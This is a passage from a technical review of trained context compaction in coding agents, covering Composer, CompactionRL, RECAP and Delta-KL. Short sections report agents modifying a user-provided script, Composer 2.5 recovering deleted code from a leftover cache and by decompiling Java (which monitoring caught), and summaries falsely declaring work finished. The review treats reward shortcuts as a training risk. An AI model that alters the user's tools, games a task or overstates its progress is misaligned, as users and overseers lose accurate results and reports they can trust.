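Cassano and Rush also print one of Composer's summaries in full, which is valuable because OpenAI encrypts the equivalent text in Codex. The summary comes from a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called make-doom-for-mips. The user supplies the source code of the video game Doom, a drawing routine that saves each frame as an image, and vm.js, a script that simulates a computer with a MIPS processor. The agent must turn the source code into a program that vm.js can run. Several strong models fail this task in the benchmark's official results.

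An early research checkpoint of Composer solved it in 170 turns. Cassano and Rush say that along the way it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to the roughly 1,000 it selected as most useful. The table gives the main contents.

| Part of the summary | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Goal | Build a program that vm.js can run, with printed output working and frames saved to an image file |
| Work so far | A small substitute for the standard C library, because vm.js numbers its system calls differently from real MIPS Linux |
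| Build settings | The compiler options that stopped an immediate crash, and a warning not to strip the program's symbol table, because vm.js uses it to find the starting point |
| Changes to vm.js | A new memory layout, because the old one ran out of memory |
| Open faults | No image had ever appeared, and the last run ended in the program's abort routine after 626,581,578 instructions |
| Next steps | Find what calls the abort routine, try giving the game more memory, check that the image file is written out properly |
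| Locations | The paths of the program, build file, library and altered script |

The summary contains much of the information specified in Anthropic's standard instruction, including which approaches failed and why, although Composer's prompt gives almost no specifics about what to include. The reasons for the failures would be the hardest part for a later segment to recover. Composer could reopen the build file and see which compiler options it had used, but the file might not record that the usual options crashed the program immediately, so the next segment might restore them. The summary can leave out the code because it is still on disk. Very short summaries therefore suit coding, but a 1,000-token summary might do worse on a task whose results exist only in the conversation.

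In the summary, the agent lists faults openly, starting with the fact that the program had never produced a frame. One suspected cause is its own earlier decision to limit the game to 4 megabytes of memory, which saved space in the simulated machine but may be too little. The agent also notes that its new memory code returns zero when the program reads outside its memory, which "can hide bugs". Here the summary alone shows that the work is unfinished, whereas the Claude harness used a feature list for this.

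The same model continues the run after the summary, but two phrases read as if a different assistant would take over. One heading covers what is left "for the next assistant", and the changes to vm.js are "important for the other assistant". Writing for a reader without context is still sensible, because the next segment starts with little more than the summary. Cursor doesn't say whether training produced this style or the base model already had it.

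The changes to vm.js deserve more attention than Cassano and Rush give them. The user had provided the script to run the finished program, and the agent changed how the script stores memory. The summary records this change prominently, which is useful because the agent could misread every test result in a later segment if it assumed the script was untouched. But the summary doesn't mention whether the user would accept the change or that the program might have to work with the original script. Cassano and Rush call the final solution correct without saying which version of vm.js ran it.

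If the solution depended on the altered script and the test accepted it, the reward would have reinforced the summary that passed the alteration on. This is hypothetical, because Cursor describes the example as a test of a checkpoint, not a training rollout. A shared reward treats a summary that carries a workaround forward the same as one that carries a good idea forward. The example also can't show how often Composer succeeds on the task, because Cursor chose it and doesn't report the number of attempts.

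### Later versions

Cursor released Composer 2 two days after the post on self-summarization. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* repeats the finding that self-summaries reduce error compared with separate prompted compaction and use "significantly fewer tokens", but it adds no scores at particular compaction triggers.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, addresses the credit assignment problem that self-summarization shares with SUPO, though it reports nothing new about summaries. Rollouts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of good calls hardly affects the final reward.

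Cursor addresses this by giving feedback at the point of the mistake. It inserts a short hint into the context just before the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. It then trains the model, without the hint, to move towards those probabilities for that step only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout. The technique could also work on a summary that leaves out a file path, with a hint to include it, but Cursor mentions only uses such as coding style, communication and tool errors.

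Composer 2.5 also shows that the worry about workarounds is realistic. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including some in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python tool and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring software.

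The next model, Grok 4.5, came from a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI launched it in July after acquiring Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't mention summarization. It also omits the model's CursorBench score, because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the training data. Four months earlier, Cursor's research team had written that CursorBench completely avoids such contamination. No one has reported that the mistake affects the March comparison, but it weakens the case for relying on a private benchmark that only its owner can check.

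Composer 2.5 stayed on sale alongside Grok 4.5. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, though Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that it keeps its agent harness. Its terminal tool now also runs models from Anthropic and Google, so customers can swap models in something close to Composer's own harness. But the company would still have to train a Composer that never learned to summarise before anyone could test one.

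## CompactionRL: training and harness varied separately

The experiment missing for Composer has been done on open models. Yujiang Li, Zhenyu Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University released it as *CompactionRL* in July 2026. Three of the five did the work as interns at Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The team trained two GLM models, each with and without compaction, and tested most of the resulting versions both ways on the same tasks.

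GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion, with 12 billion active. The team first fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on recorded runs of the newer GLM-4.7, so the version used here isn't quite the public model.

### How a rollout passes from one window to the next

Let C be the number of tokens the model may hold at once and |h_t| the length of the history after step t. The harness compacts when

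$$C - |h_t| < T_{\text{comp}}$$

The threshold T_comp was 10,240 tokens, which is also the maximum length of a reply, so there is always room for one full reply until compaction triggers. C was 64,000 tokens for Flash and 80,000 for Air, so the first compaction happens at roughly 54,000 and 70,000 tokens. A rollout can compact at most three times, so it can use up to four windows.

The harness then adds a long summarising instruction that asks for nine things, including the user's requests, the files examined or changed, the errors met and the work still pending. The model writes the summary S_t, and the next window opens with

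$$s \;+\; \text{template}(S_t) \;+\; z_{t-1} \;+\; z_t$$

Here s is the system prompt, the plus signs join text, and the template is a fixed passage containing the summary and an instruction to continue. Each z is one step, which consists of a model reply and the tool result that followed. The last two steps therefore remain word for word, whereas SUPO doesn't keep the most recent steps.

The user's original instruction doesn't appear in this formula. The harness copies it into every request for a summary, so the model can restate the task from the original each time and errors don't have to build up over several compactions. But the agent that continues may see only the restatement. The paper is inconsistent on this point. A prompt in its appendix describes the second window as opening with the original instruction, so the harness may put it back.

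### How the reward reaches each token

As in SUPO, every segment receives the reward for the finished task, and training covers both the summaries and the work. Li and colleagues added no separate reward for the summaries, because a hand-designed measure of quality might miss details that later work needs. But they changed how the shared reward is converted into a score for each token.

SUPO scores an attempt against others at the same task, so training must wait for the slowest of the group. Compaction makes that wait longer, since some attempts compact three times and others never do. Meanwhile the model keeps updating on other data, and by the time the group is complete its attempts come from an outdated version. CompactionRL instead uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that can learn from one attempt per task. PPO needs a second network, the critic, which starts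 as a copy of the model and learns to predict the eventual reward from the text in the window. If V(x_t) is its prediction at token t, the change in outlook at that token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

where r_t is the reward, which is zero until the end, and γ is a discount that the team set to 1. The advantage of a token adds up the changes that come after it, with weights that shrink by a factor λ slightly below 1:

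$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

Because λ is close to 1, the advantage is roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that moment. In the tax-rate example from the SUPO section, suppose two attempts fail, one after a summary that names the file and one after a summary that omits it. GRPO might give all the later work −1 in both. A good critic reading the two new windows might predict 0.7 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The later work then gets about −0.7 in the first attempt and −0.2 in the second, a smaller penalty because the agent was already unlikely to succeed without the file name.

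The team also averages the loss over tokens and not over segments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(s,i) \in \mathcal{M}} \min\!\big(\rho_{s,i}\hat A_{s,i},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{s,i}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{s,i}\big)$$

M is the set of all tokens the model wrote in the batch, and ρ is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single update. Dividing by |M| matters for compaction because it gives each token the same weight. Averaging within each segment first would have made a token in a 1,000-token summary count ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token stretch of work. It would also have made a rollout with three compactions, which has four stretches of work and three summaries, count seven times as much as a rollout that finished in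 one window.

The remaining correction concerns time. Training handles the segments separately and places the final reward at the end of each, so a summary written early in a long rollout looks as if success followed immediately. CompactionRL multiplies the advantages in segment s by a further discount:

$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

A^loc is the advantage computed inside the segment, and N_{>s} is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments. Suppose the model writes 30,000 tokens in a rollout, 10,000 of them in the first segment. The team sets λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the response. If l means the whole rollout, λ is 1 − 1/45,000, and the first segment's advantages shrink to 64% of their local value. The weight on the final reward for the first token falls from 0.80 to 0.51, which is the weight it would have in one unbroken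 rollout.

Li and colleagues call this an approximation. An exact calculation would include the critic's prediction for the new window in the score of the summary that opened it, and so judge the summary directly. They left this out because it would make the segments depend on one another and slow training down. A summary is therefore still judged mainly by how the whole task ended. *RECAP* (2026), a later method, starts from this weakness.

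### Changing only the summariser

Before training, the team measured how much the summary matters by changing only the model that wrote it. GLM-4.7-Flash did the rest of the work on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Summaries written by | Tasks solved | Summaries per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.126 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash itself | 50.5% | 1.075 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.010 |

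The best and worst summarisers differ by 13 tasks out of 200. Unlike the earlier comparisons of Claude models, this one separates the effect of better summaries from that of a better worker. The lower two rows differ by ten tasks and the upper two by three. The table gives no error ranges, so the three-task difference could easily be chance.

The model gained 5.0 points from using Qwen3.5-27B's summaries, without any training. Full CompactionRL training later gained it 5.5 points. But a stronger summariser can do more than preserve facts, because it reads the whole history and may notice a bug the worker missed, then write the diagnosis under "next steps". With about one summary per attempt, this is like consulting a better programmer once. Weak summarisers did surprisingly little harm. Using summaries from the Qwen3-30B-A3B family lowered Flash's score by only 1.5 points, although public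 reports give a later version of that model only 25.2% on the full benchmark.

### The crossed comparison

For the main experiment, the team trained on open coding tasks and tested on the same 200 problems and on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every test used the Terminus-KIRA harness, with up to 250 turns. "Ordinary training" below means PPO in a single window with no compaction. In the one-window columns, the attempt ends when the window is full, at 64,000 tokens for Flash and 80,000 for Air. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over three test runs.

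| Version | SWE-bench Verified, one window | SWE-bench Verified, compaction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one window | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, untrained | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| Flash, ordinary training | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Flash, CompactionRL without summary loss | – | 54.5 ± 1.2 | – | 12.4 ± 0.0 |
| Flash, CompactionRL | – | 56.0 ± 0.4 | – | 20.2 ± 0.9 |
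| Air, untrained | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 18.0 ± 2.8 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Air, ordinary training | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 20.2 ± 3.7 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
| Air, CompactionRL without summary loss | – | 64.5 ± 2.4 | – | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
| Air, CompactionRL | 59.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | – | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, compaction raises Flash's score by 3.2 points before training and lowers it by 4.3 points after ordinary training. The interaction, the difference between those two effects, is −4.3 − 3.2 = −7.5 points. Ordinary training raises the score by 5.2 points in a single window but lowers it by 2.3 points in a harness that compacts, so someone who tested this model only with compaction would conclude that the training had failed.

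The same calculation for Air gives the opposite sign. Compaction adds 2.0 points to the untrained model's score and 4.2 points after ordinary training, so the interaction is +2.2. If the three runs are independent, the reported deviations imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for Flash's interaction and 1.8 for Air's. Flash's loss is therefore probably real on these tasks, but Air's interaction could be zero. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction is −3.4 for Flash and about zero for Air.

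Nobody has explained why the two models differ. They come from one company and were trained with the same algorithm and harness, but Air is larger, worked in a bigger window and had its extra fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say only that the benefit of ordinary training doesn't transfer consistently to compacted runs. Flash practised only in a single window, so it may have learned habits that stopped working after compaction, such as relying on exact text that the summary then removed.

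The Air results also include a score for the compaction-trained model with compaction switched off, which most studies lack. This completes the comparison described in the first section. The score rises 8.1 points, from 58.3% with ordinary training in one window to 66.4% with CompactionRL and compaction. Training with compaction adds 0.8 points on its own, the harness adds 4.2 on its own, and the remaining 3.1 appear only when both are present. The standard error of the 3.1-point effect is about 1.5, so the effect is probably above zero but poorly measured. The team reports no single-window score for Flash after CompactionRL.

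The paper reports larger headline gains because it compares CompactionRL with the untrained model under compaction. Those gains are 5.5 and 6.7 points for Flash on the two benchmarks and 6.6 and 4.9 for Air, but part of them comes from practice at coding. Compared with the ordinarily trained model in whichever setting suits it better, the gains are 3.5 and 3.3 points for Flash and 3.9 and 2.6 for Air. These are fairer estimates of what training with compaction added.

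The error ranges show how much a score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with different tasks. Of the 200 SWE-bench problems, 106 come from a single project, Django. The benchmark also has the faulty tests already described, though they affect all versions alike. The team repeated the CompactionRL training with two random seeds and reports similar results, but gives no figures.

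### Writing summaries and continuing from them

The rows "without summary loss" separate two skills, writing summaries and continuing from them, that OpenAI's phrase "natively trained" does not distinguish. In these runs the model trained on compacted histories, but the loss excluded the summary tokens. The model could learn to continue from summaries, while its way of writing them changed only as a side effect.

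For Flash on SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement comes from training the model to continue after compaction. With compaction on, this raises the score from 48.2% after ordinary training to 54.5%, and training the summaries as well adds another 1.5 points. For Air, the two steps add about the same amount, 2.0 and 1.9 points.

The results differ on Terminal-Bench, where Flash solved 11 of the 89 tasks in every run without the summary loss, no better than after ordinary training, and an average of 18 with it. Compaction had lowered the scores of both the untrained and the ordinarily trained Flash, but it clearly raised the score once the summaries were trained. Air's score fell from 23.6% to 21.7% without the summary loss and rose to 26.2% with it. A plausible reason is that a repair to a Python project leaves most of its state in files the agent can reread. A terminal task also depends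 on things such as which commands failed and which background programs are running, and the summary may be the agent's only record of those.

### A window long enough to need no summary

Compaction with three summaries lets Air use up to 320,000 tokens, while a single window limits it to 80,000, so some of the benefit could come from the extra tokens. The team therefore trained another Air model in the ordinary way with a 160,000-token window, which it considered long enough to hold a whole attempt. It then tested each version in an uncompacted 160,000-token window and with compaction at a peak length of 80,000.

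| Version of Air | SWE-bench Verified, compaction | SWE-bench Verified, 160K window | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compaction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 160K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 2.1 |
| Ordinary training at 160K | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 23.2 ± 2.8 | 22.1 ± 1.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |

The untrained model does equally well with compaction and in the long window, so the extra tokens that compaction allows make little difference to it. CompactionRL scores highest, at 66.4%, when it can compact. In the long window it drops to 61.8%, 2.2 points below the model trained for a long window.

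SUPO's model, by contrast, scored about the same in one long window as with summaries, which suggested that SUPO had mostly taught it to keep searching. The CompactionRL model improved at a skill it uses only when the harness compacts. Some of its 4.6-point drop without compaction may also come from the unfamiliar length, since it had never seen more than 80,000 tokens at once in training.

The ability to work across compaction is clearly in the model's parameters, because the untrained Air scores 6.6 points lower in the identical harness. But if it were a skill independent of the harness, rather than a fit between the two, it should also give some advantage over ordinary training in a long window. It gives none on SWE-bench, and on Terminal-Bench CompactionRL leads the ordinarily trained model by only 2.1 points, which is roughly two tasks and within the noise. The paper lists this among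 its limitations and leaves extending the benefits to single-window use for further study.

The fit isn't a narrow one, at least within this harness. The team varied the compaction settings of the trained Air model on SWE-bench Verified without retraining it:

| Setting changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None (80K window, three compactions, last two steps kept) | 66.4 ± 0.7 |
| 64K window | 65.5 ± 1.7 |
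| 32K window | 63.0 ± 0.5 |
| No recent steps kept | 66.0 ± 0.5 |
| At most one compaction | 65.3 ± 1.5 |
| No compaction | 59.1 ± 2.2 |

Even with windows less than half the size it trained in, the trained model scores 3.2 points higher than the untrained one at full size. It also barely needs the verbatim tail, which suggests its summaries carry the latest state well enough. The team didn't vary the wording of the summarising instruction, the resume template or the harness. It also didn't repeat the summariser swap with the trained model, although the software for that test already existed. Giving untrained Flash the summaries written by CompactionRL Flash, and the reverse, would show whether the trained summaries help other models or only the model that wrote them.

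The study's results are good evidence about working across one compaction, but little evidence about working across the dozen or more that a day-long task might need. The first compaction accounts for 6.2 of the 7.3 points this model gains from compaction, and the second and third add only 1.1. The summariser test also averaged about one summary per attempt.

### Longer summaries, judged by Claude

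Composer writes short summaries, but Air's summaries became steadily longer and more detailed during CompactionRL training. In the run without the summary loss, they became shorter. The difference from Composer may come from the reward. CompactionRL has no equivalent of Cursor's length penalty, so the only drawback of a longer summary is the space it takes up in the model's next window. Trained compaction therefore has no natural summary length that readers could use to judge quality.

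Reasoning per turn also grew under CompactionRL and shrank in the other runs. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to use its larger effective budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the CompactionRL model made more tool calls and compacted more often than the model with ordinary training, but did both less than the untrained model. Greater persistence may therefore explain part of its lead over ordinary training, but it can't explain its lead over the untrained model.

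To check the summaries directly, the team had Claude Opus 5 grade each one three times, from 0 to 5 on five criteria. The summaries came from 79 SWE-bench tasks on which the model trained with CompactionRL, the model trained the ordinary way, or both had compacted their context.

| Criterion | Ordinary training | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Records the current state correctly | 3.28 | 3.53 |
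| Records failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Gives valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Helps the later work | 3.05 | 3.15 |

The overall difference was small, at 0.22 points, and only just distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.02 to 0.42). The better evidence is that the share of scores from 0 to 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. On tasks where both models compacted, the CompactionRL model solved 38.10% and the ordinarily trained model solved 28.57%. Those percentages match 8 and 6 successes out of 21, or a multiple of that, so this gap may come from very few tasks.

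The low-graded summaries had three recurring faults. Some noted that tests had failed but gave the wrong cause. Some described a temporary debugging change as the final solution. Others said the work was complete because the tests passed, although the code still broke an explicit requirement. This last fault supports the idea, from the discussion of context anxiety, that a summary can carry into the next window a premature belief that the work is finished.

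In one example, the ordinarily trained model's summary reported an old database failure as current, even though a later test run had succeeded. In the next segment, the model kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and the attempt failed. The summary from the model trained with CompactionRL recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source, and the agent repaired the file and finished the task.

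### The ablations and the rerun of SUPO

The team removed two of its corrections from Air's training, one at a time, and also reran SUPO on the same model. All versions ran with compaction.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| SUPO, rerun | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |
| CompactionRL, no averaging over tokens | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
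| CompactionRL, no discount for later tokens | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |

Without averaging over tokens, training loses 6.4 of its 6.6-point gain on SWE-bench, because short summaries and the rollouts that compact most often dominate what the model learns. Without the discount, it loses 3.4 points. These losses add up to more than the whole gain, so each component evidently matters more when the other is present.

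The rerun of SUPO gained 2.0 points over the untrained model on SWE-bench and none on Terminal-Bench. Its SWE-bench score was slightly below the 62.5% from ordinary training with compaction switched on only for the test. The SUPO paper reported a gain of 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but with a different model and 32,000-token windows, which make summaries much more frequent.

SUPO and CompactionRL used similar amounts of computing power in the rerun. Each trained on the same 1,405 tasks and generated roughly 11,000 rollouts and 450 million tokens. SUPO took 1,600 GPU-hours and CompactionRL took 1,472. Li and colleagues credit the critic for CompactionRL's advantage, but the methods may differ in other ways. They don't say whether the rerun averaged its loss over tokens, or whether it kept SUPO's practice of leaving unfinished attempts out of training, a rule that mattered a great deal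 in the original study. The averaging alone changed CompactionRL's score by 6.4 points, so the 4.6-point gap to SUPO can't confidently be attributed to the critic.

### From the experiment to GLM-5.2

The abstract of *CompactionRL* states that Z.ai uses the method in the reinforcement learning of GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters. This is the clearest public statement that a developer trained a flagship model with compaction using a fully published method. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026 and extended its context window to one million tokens, from GLM-5.1's 200,000.

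The statement omits how much compaction GLM-5.2 saw in training, at what peak length, and what it contributed. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that earlier GLM models learned through GRPO, and lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. The paper has no scores comparing GLM-5.2 with and without the method. A context window five times as large also lets the model work much longer before any compaction, which could itself explain better performance on long runs. If the long-window result for Air carries over to GLM-5.2, this part of the training adds little on tasks that fit within its million-token window.

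According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, announced in August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training. Its score rose from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming jobs, and from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Neither a new base model nor a larger context window can explain those gains.

That post-training included reinforcement learning with compaction. *GLM 5.3*, an explanation by Baseten, which hosts the model, describes "SAO with compaction". SAO is the single-rollout method that CompactionRL builds on. The explanation also describes other parts of the post-training, including new long tasks modelled on the work of human experts, automatic checks against reward shortcuts, and training in which stronger teacher models grade the student's text token by token. Z.ai also ran SWE-Marathon with a million-token window, but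 the model card doesn't report how often an attempt filled it.

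## RECAP: judging a summary by how it changes later actions

SUPO, Composer and CompactionRL judge a summary mainly by whether the whole task succeeded, a weak signal when hundreds of later choices also affect the result. Jiang, Brbic and Moor, of the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, add a more direct signal in *RECAP* (November 2026). They reason that a good summary leaves the agent acting as it would with its full history. RECAP keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds a penalty when the agent departs from that behaviour.

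### Measuring the change in behaviour

When the context reaches its limit, the model writes a summary m. The next window opens with the original task, the summary and the latest step word for word. The context just before compaction is h, and the shortened one is h̃. The model continues from h̃ until the next compaction or the end of the task. The training software then puts h in front of the tokens the model wrote after h̃ and has the model compute each token's probability. This needs no second rollout because those tokens already exist.

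Every token in the continuation therefore has two probability distributions, one from the agent with the summary (p) and one from the agent with the full history (q). The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here v runs over every token the model could write next. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it is large when the agent with the summary favours tokens that the agent with the full history would rarely choose. Adding it up over the continuation gives what Jiang and colleagues call the behaviour distortion of the summary:

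$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\Big]$$

The text between the compaction and token j is s_j, and the average is over continuations that start from the summary.

In the tax-rate example from the SUPO section, suppose the agent must choose between the right file and a newer one with a similar name. With its full history, it picks the right file with probability 0.9. With a summary that names the file, the probability is 0.8, and with one that omits the name, it is 0.2. The divergences are about 0.04 and 1.36. The summary that omits the name gets a worse score as soon as the agent opens a file, even if the agent later recovers and passes the tests.

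The "full history" h is only the current context window. At the second compaction, that window begins with the first summary, so the second summary isn't penalised for leaving out a fact that the first one lost. The measurement also stops at the next compaction, so a summary gets no credit from this signal for keeping a fact that the agent needs only later. The task reward still covers such facts, but with all the noise that RECAP is meant to reduce.

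### A reward for the summary and a teacher for the actions

The training should lower D(m), and the model's parameters θ affect it in two ways. They determine which summary the model writes, and they determine how it acts once it has that summary. The product rule separates these effects:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_m[-D(m)] = \mathbb{E}_m\big[-D(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_m\big[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\big]$$

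The first term on the right side has the same form as the policy gradient in SUPO, with −D(m) in place of the task reward. Every token of the summary shares this reward. Jiang and colleagues estimate it from the single continuation in the rollout, average it over that continuation's tokens, and compare it with the scores that other attempts at the same task received at the same compaction.

The other term holds the summary fixed and changes the actions. Jiang and colleagues approximate it by giving each action token a its own advantage:

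$$A = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde h, s)}$$

This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. After the summary that omits the file name, opening the right file gets log(0.9/0.2) ≈ +1.5 and opening the wrong one gets log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1. The approximation ignores how each token changes the situation for later ones.

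The example also shows a weakness of the action signal. An agent that doesn't know the path should probably search for it again. But the teacher knows the path and would give a repeated search a low probability, so the signal would discourage a sensible way to recover. Only a better summary can supply the missing path. The action signal is most useful when the summary contains the fact but the agent fails to use it.

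RECAP multiplies both signals by a weight λ and adds them to the advantage from the task reward. Training takes about as long as with the task reward alone.

### Results with a 32,000-token limit

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off. For web research, they trained on 300 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested on another 150. For coding, they trained on 300 SWE-smith tasks and tested on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt allowed up to three compactions. The baseline used only the task reward to train both summaries and actions, as SUPO does. The table gives the percentage solved, with the standard deviation over four test runs.

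| Training | Peak length | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7 ± 3.1 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |
| Task reward only | 32K, compaction | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| RECAP | 32K, compaction | 62.8 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |
| None | 128K, no compaction | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 49.8 ± 2.1 |
| Task reward only | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 1.2 |

On web research, RECAP scores within a point of the model that trained and worked in a context window four times as large. It beats training on the task reward alone by 4.6 points, or about seven questions, but scores vary by several points between test runs. Its 4.3-point gain on coding is more reliable, because it amounts to more than 20 problems and scores vary less between runs, though it closes only about half of the 8.7-point gap to the long-window model.

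Training with the task reward alone raised the compacting model's coding score by only 1.0 point, compared with 5.7 points for training with the same reward in a long window. CompactionRL also reports little gain on coding tasks from its rerun of SUPO.

RECAP's agent made 19.9 tool calls per web question, against 23.4 for the baseline, and 145.6 per coding problem, against 158.9. Greater persistence therefore doesn't explain its gains, though it may explain much of SUPO's gain on web research.

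The coding gain does depend on the weight λ. Jiang and colleagues tried four values and chose the best on 100 separate validation problems.

| λ | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60.0% | 51.1% |
| 0.1 | 62.8% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 46.5% |
| 1.0 | 62.3% | 49.8% |

Every value of λ beats the baseline on web research. On coding, two of the four values score slightly below it, and scores fall and then rise as λ grows, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of λ. The error ranges in the main results cover repeated tests, not repeated training, so they wouldn't show this variation.

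### Removing one signal at a time

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two new signals. All four versions below kept the task reward, which applies to both summaries and actions. Summary lengths are averages per compaction, presumably in tokens.

| Signals added | BrowseComp-Plus | Summary length | SWE-bench Verified | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 1,146 | 46.8% | 966 |
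| Summary only | 56.7% | 1,788 | 47.9% | 917 |
| Actions only | 60.3% | 468 | 47.1% | 557 |
| Both | 62.8% | 709 | 51.1% | 1,003 |

The summary signal alone changes the two scores by −1.5 and +1.1 points, and the action signal alone changes them by +2.1 and +0.3. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise. The separate effects sum to 0.6 and 1.4 points, but using both signals together adds 4.6 and 4.3. Most of the improvement therefore appears only when the model learns to write summaries and act on them at the same time.

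A plausible reason is that the summary's score depends on the agent that reads it. If the agent tends to ignore a fact in its summary, including that fact doesn't bring the agent's behaviour closer to the full-history agent's, so the summariser isn't rewarded for including it. On web research, the model trained with the summary signal alone wrote much longer summaries and scored no better. Once the agent learns to use what it reads, useful details start to lower the distortion, and the summary signal can reward them.

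CompactionRL's runs with and without the summary loss likewise suggested that both skills matter.

### Window sizes not used in training

The trained models also worked in windows of other sizes. Jiang and colleagues fixed the total at 128,000 tokens and divided it into eight windows of 16,000, four of 32,000, two of 64,000 or a single window. The smallest size allows seven compactions, more than twice the maximum in training.

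On BrowseComp-Plus, RECAP's accuracy stayed at 60–63% at context limits from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 16,000, it was well ahead of the two models trained with the task reward alone, one with compaction and the other in a 128,000-token window. The long-window model did well in a full window but much worse once it had to compact, as Flash did after ordinary training in the CompactionRL study.

On SWE-bench Verified, RECAP beat the task-reward model trained at 32,000 tokens at every window size, including the single window with no compaction. RECAP must therefore have learned something that helps even without summaries, perhaps a habit of not repeating steps. Jiang and colleagues claim a lead over the long-window model only where the harness has to compact.

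These tests are better evidence about repeated compaction than CompactionRL's, where most of the benefit came from the first summary. But they use only one small model, one summarising instruction and a total of 128,000 tokens. The hypothetical two-million-token task in the first section is more than 15 times as long.

### Delta-KL: training only the summariser

Also in November 2026, Cao and Xie's *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* applied the same principle to a separate summariser. The model that does the reasoning, called the solver, never changes. The reward, Delta-KL, does not use correct answers. The solver works through mathematics problems and puzzles in one long chain of reasoning without tools.

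The solver first reasons for 4,096 tokens. From that point it writes eight continuations with everything still in view. Cao and Xie store these and use them to test every candidate summary. If a is the full reasoning so far, s is a summary plus the last 128 tokens, and y_i is a token in a stored continuation, the summary's effect on that token is

$$\Delta_i(s) = \log \pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid a, y_{<i})$$

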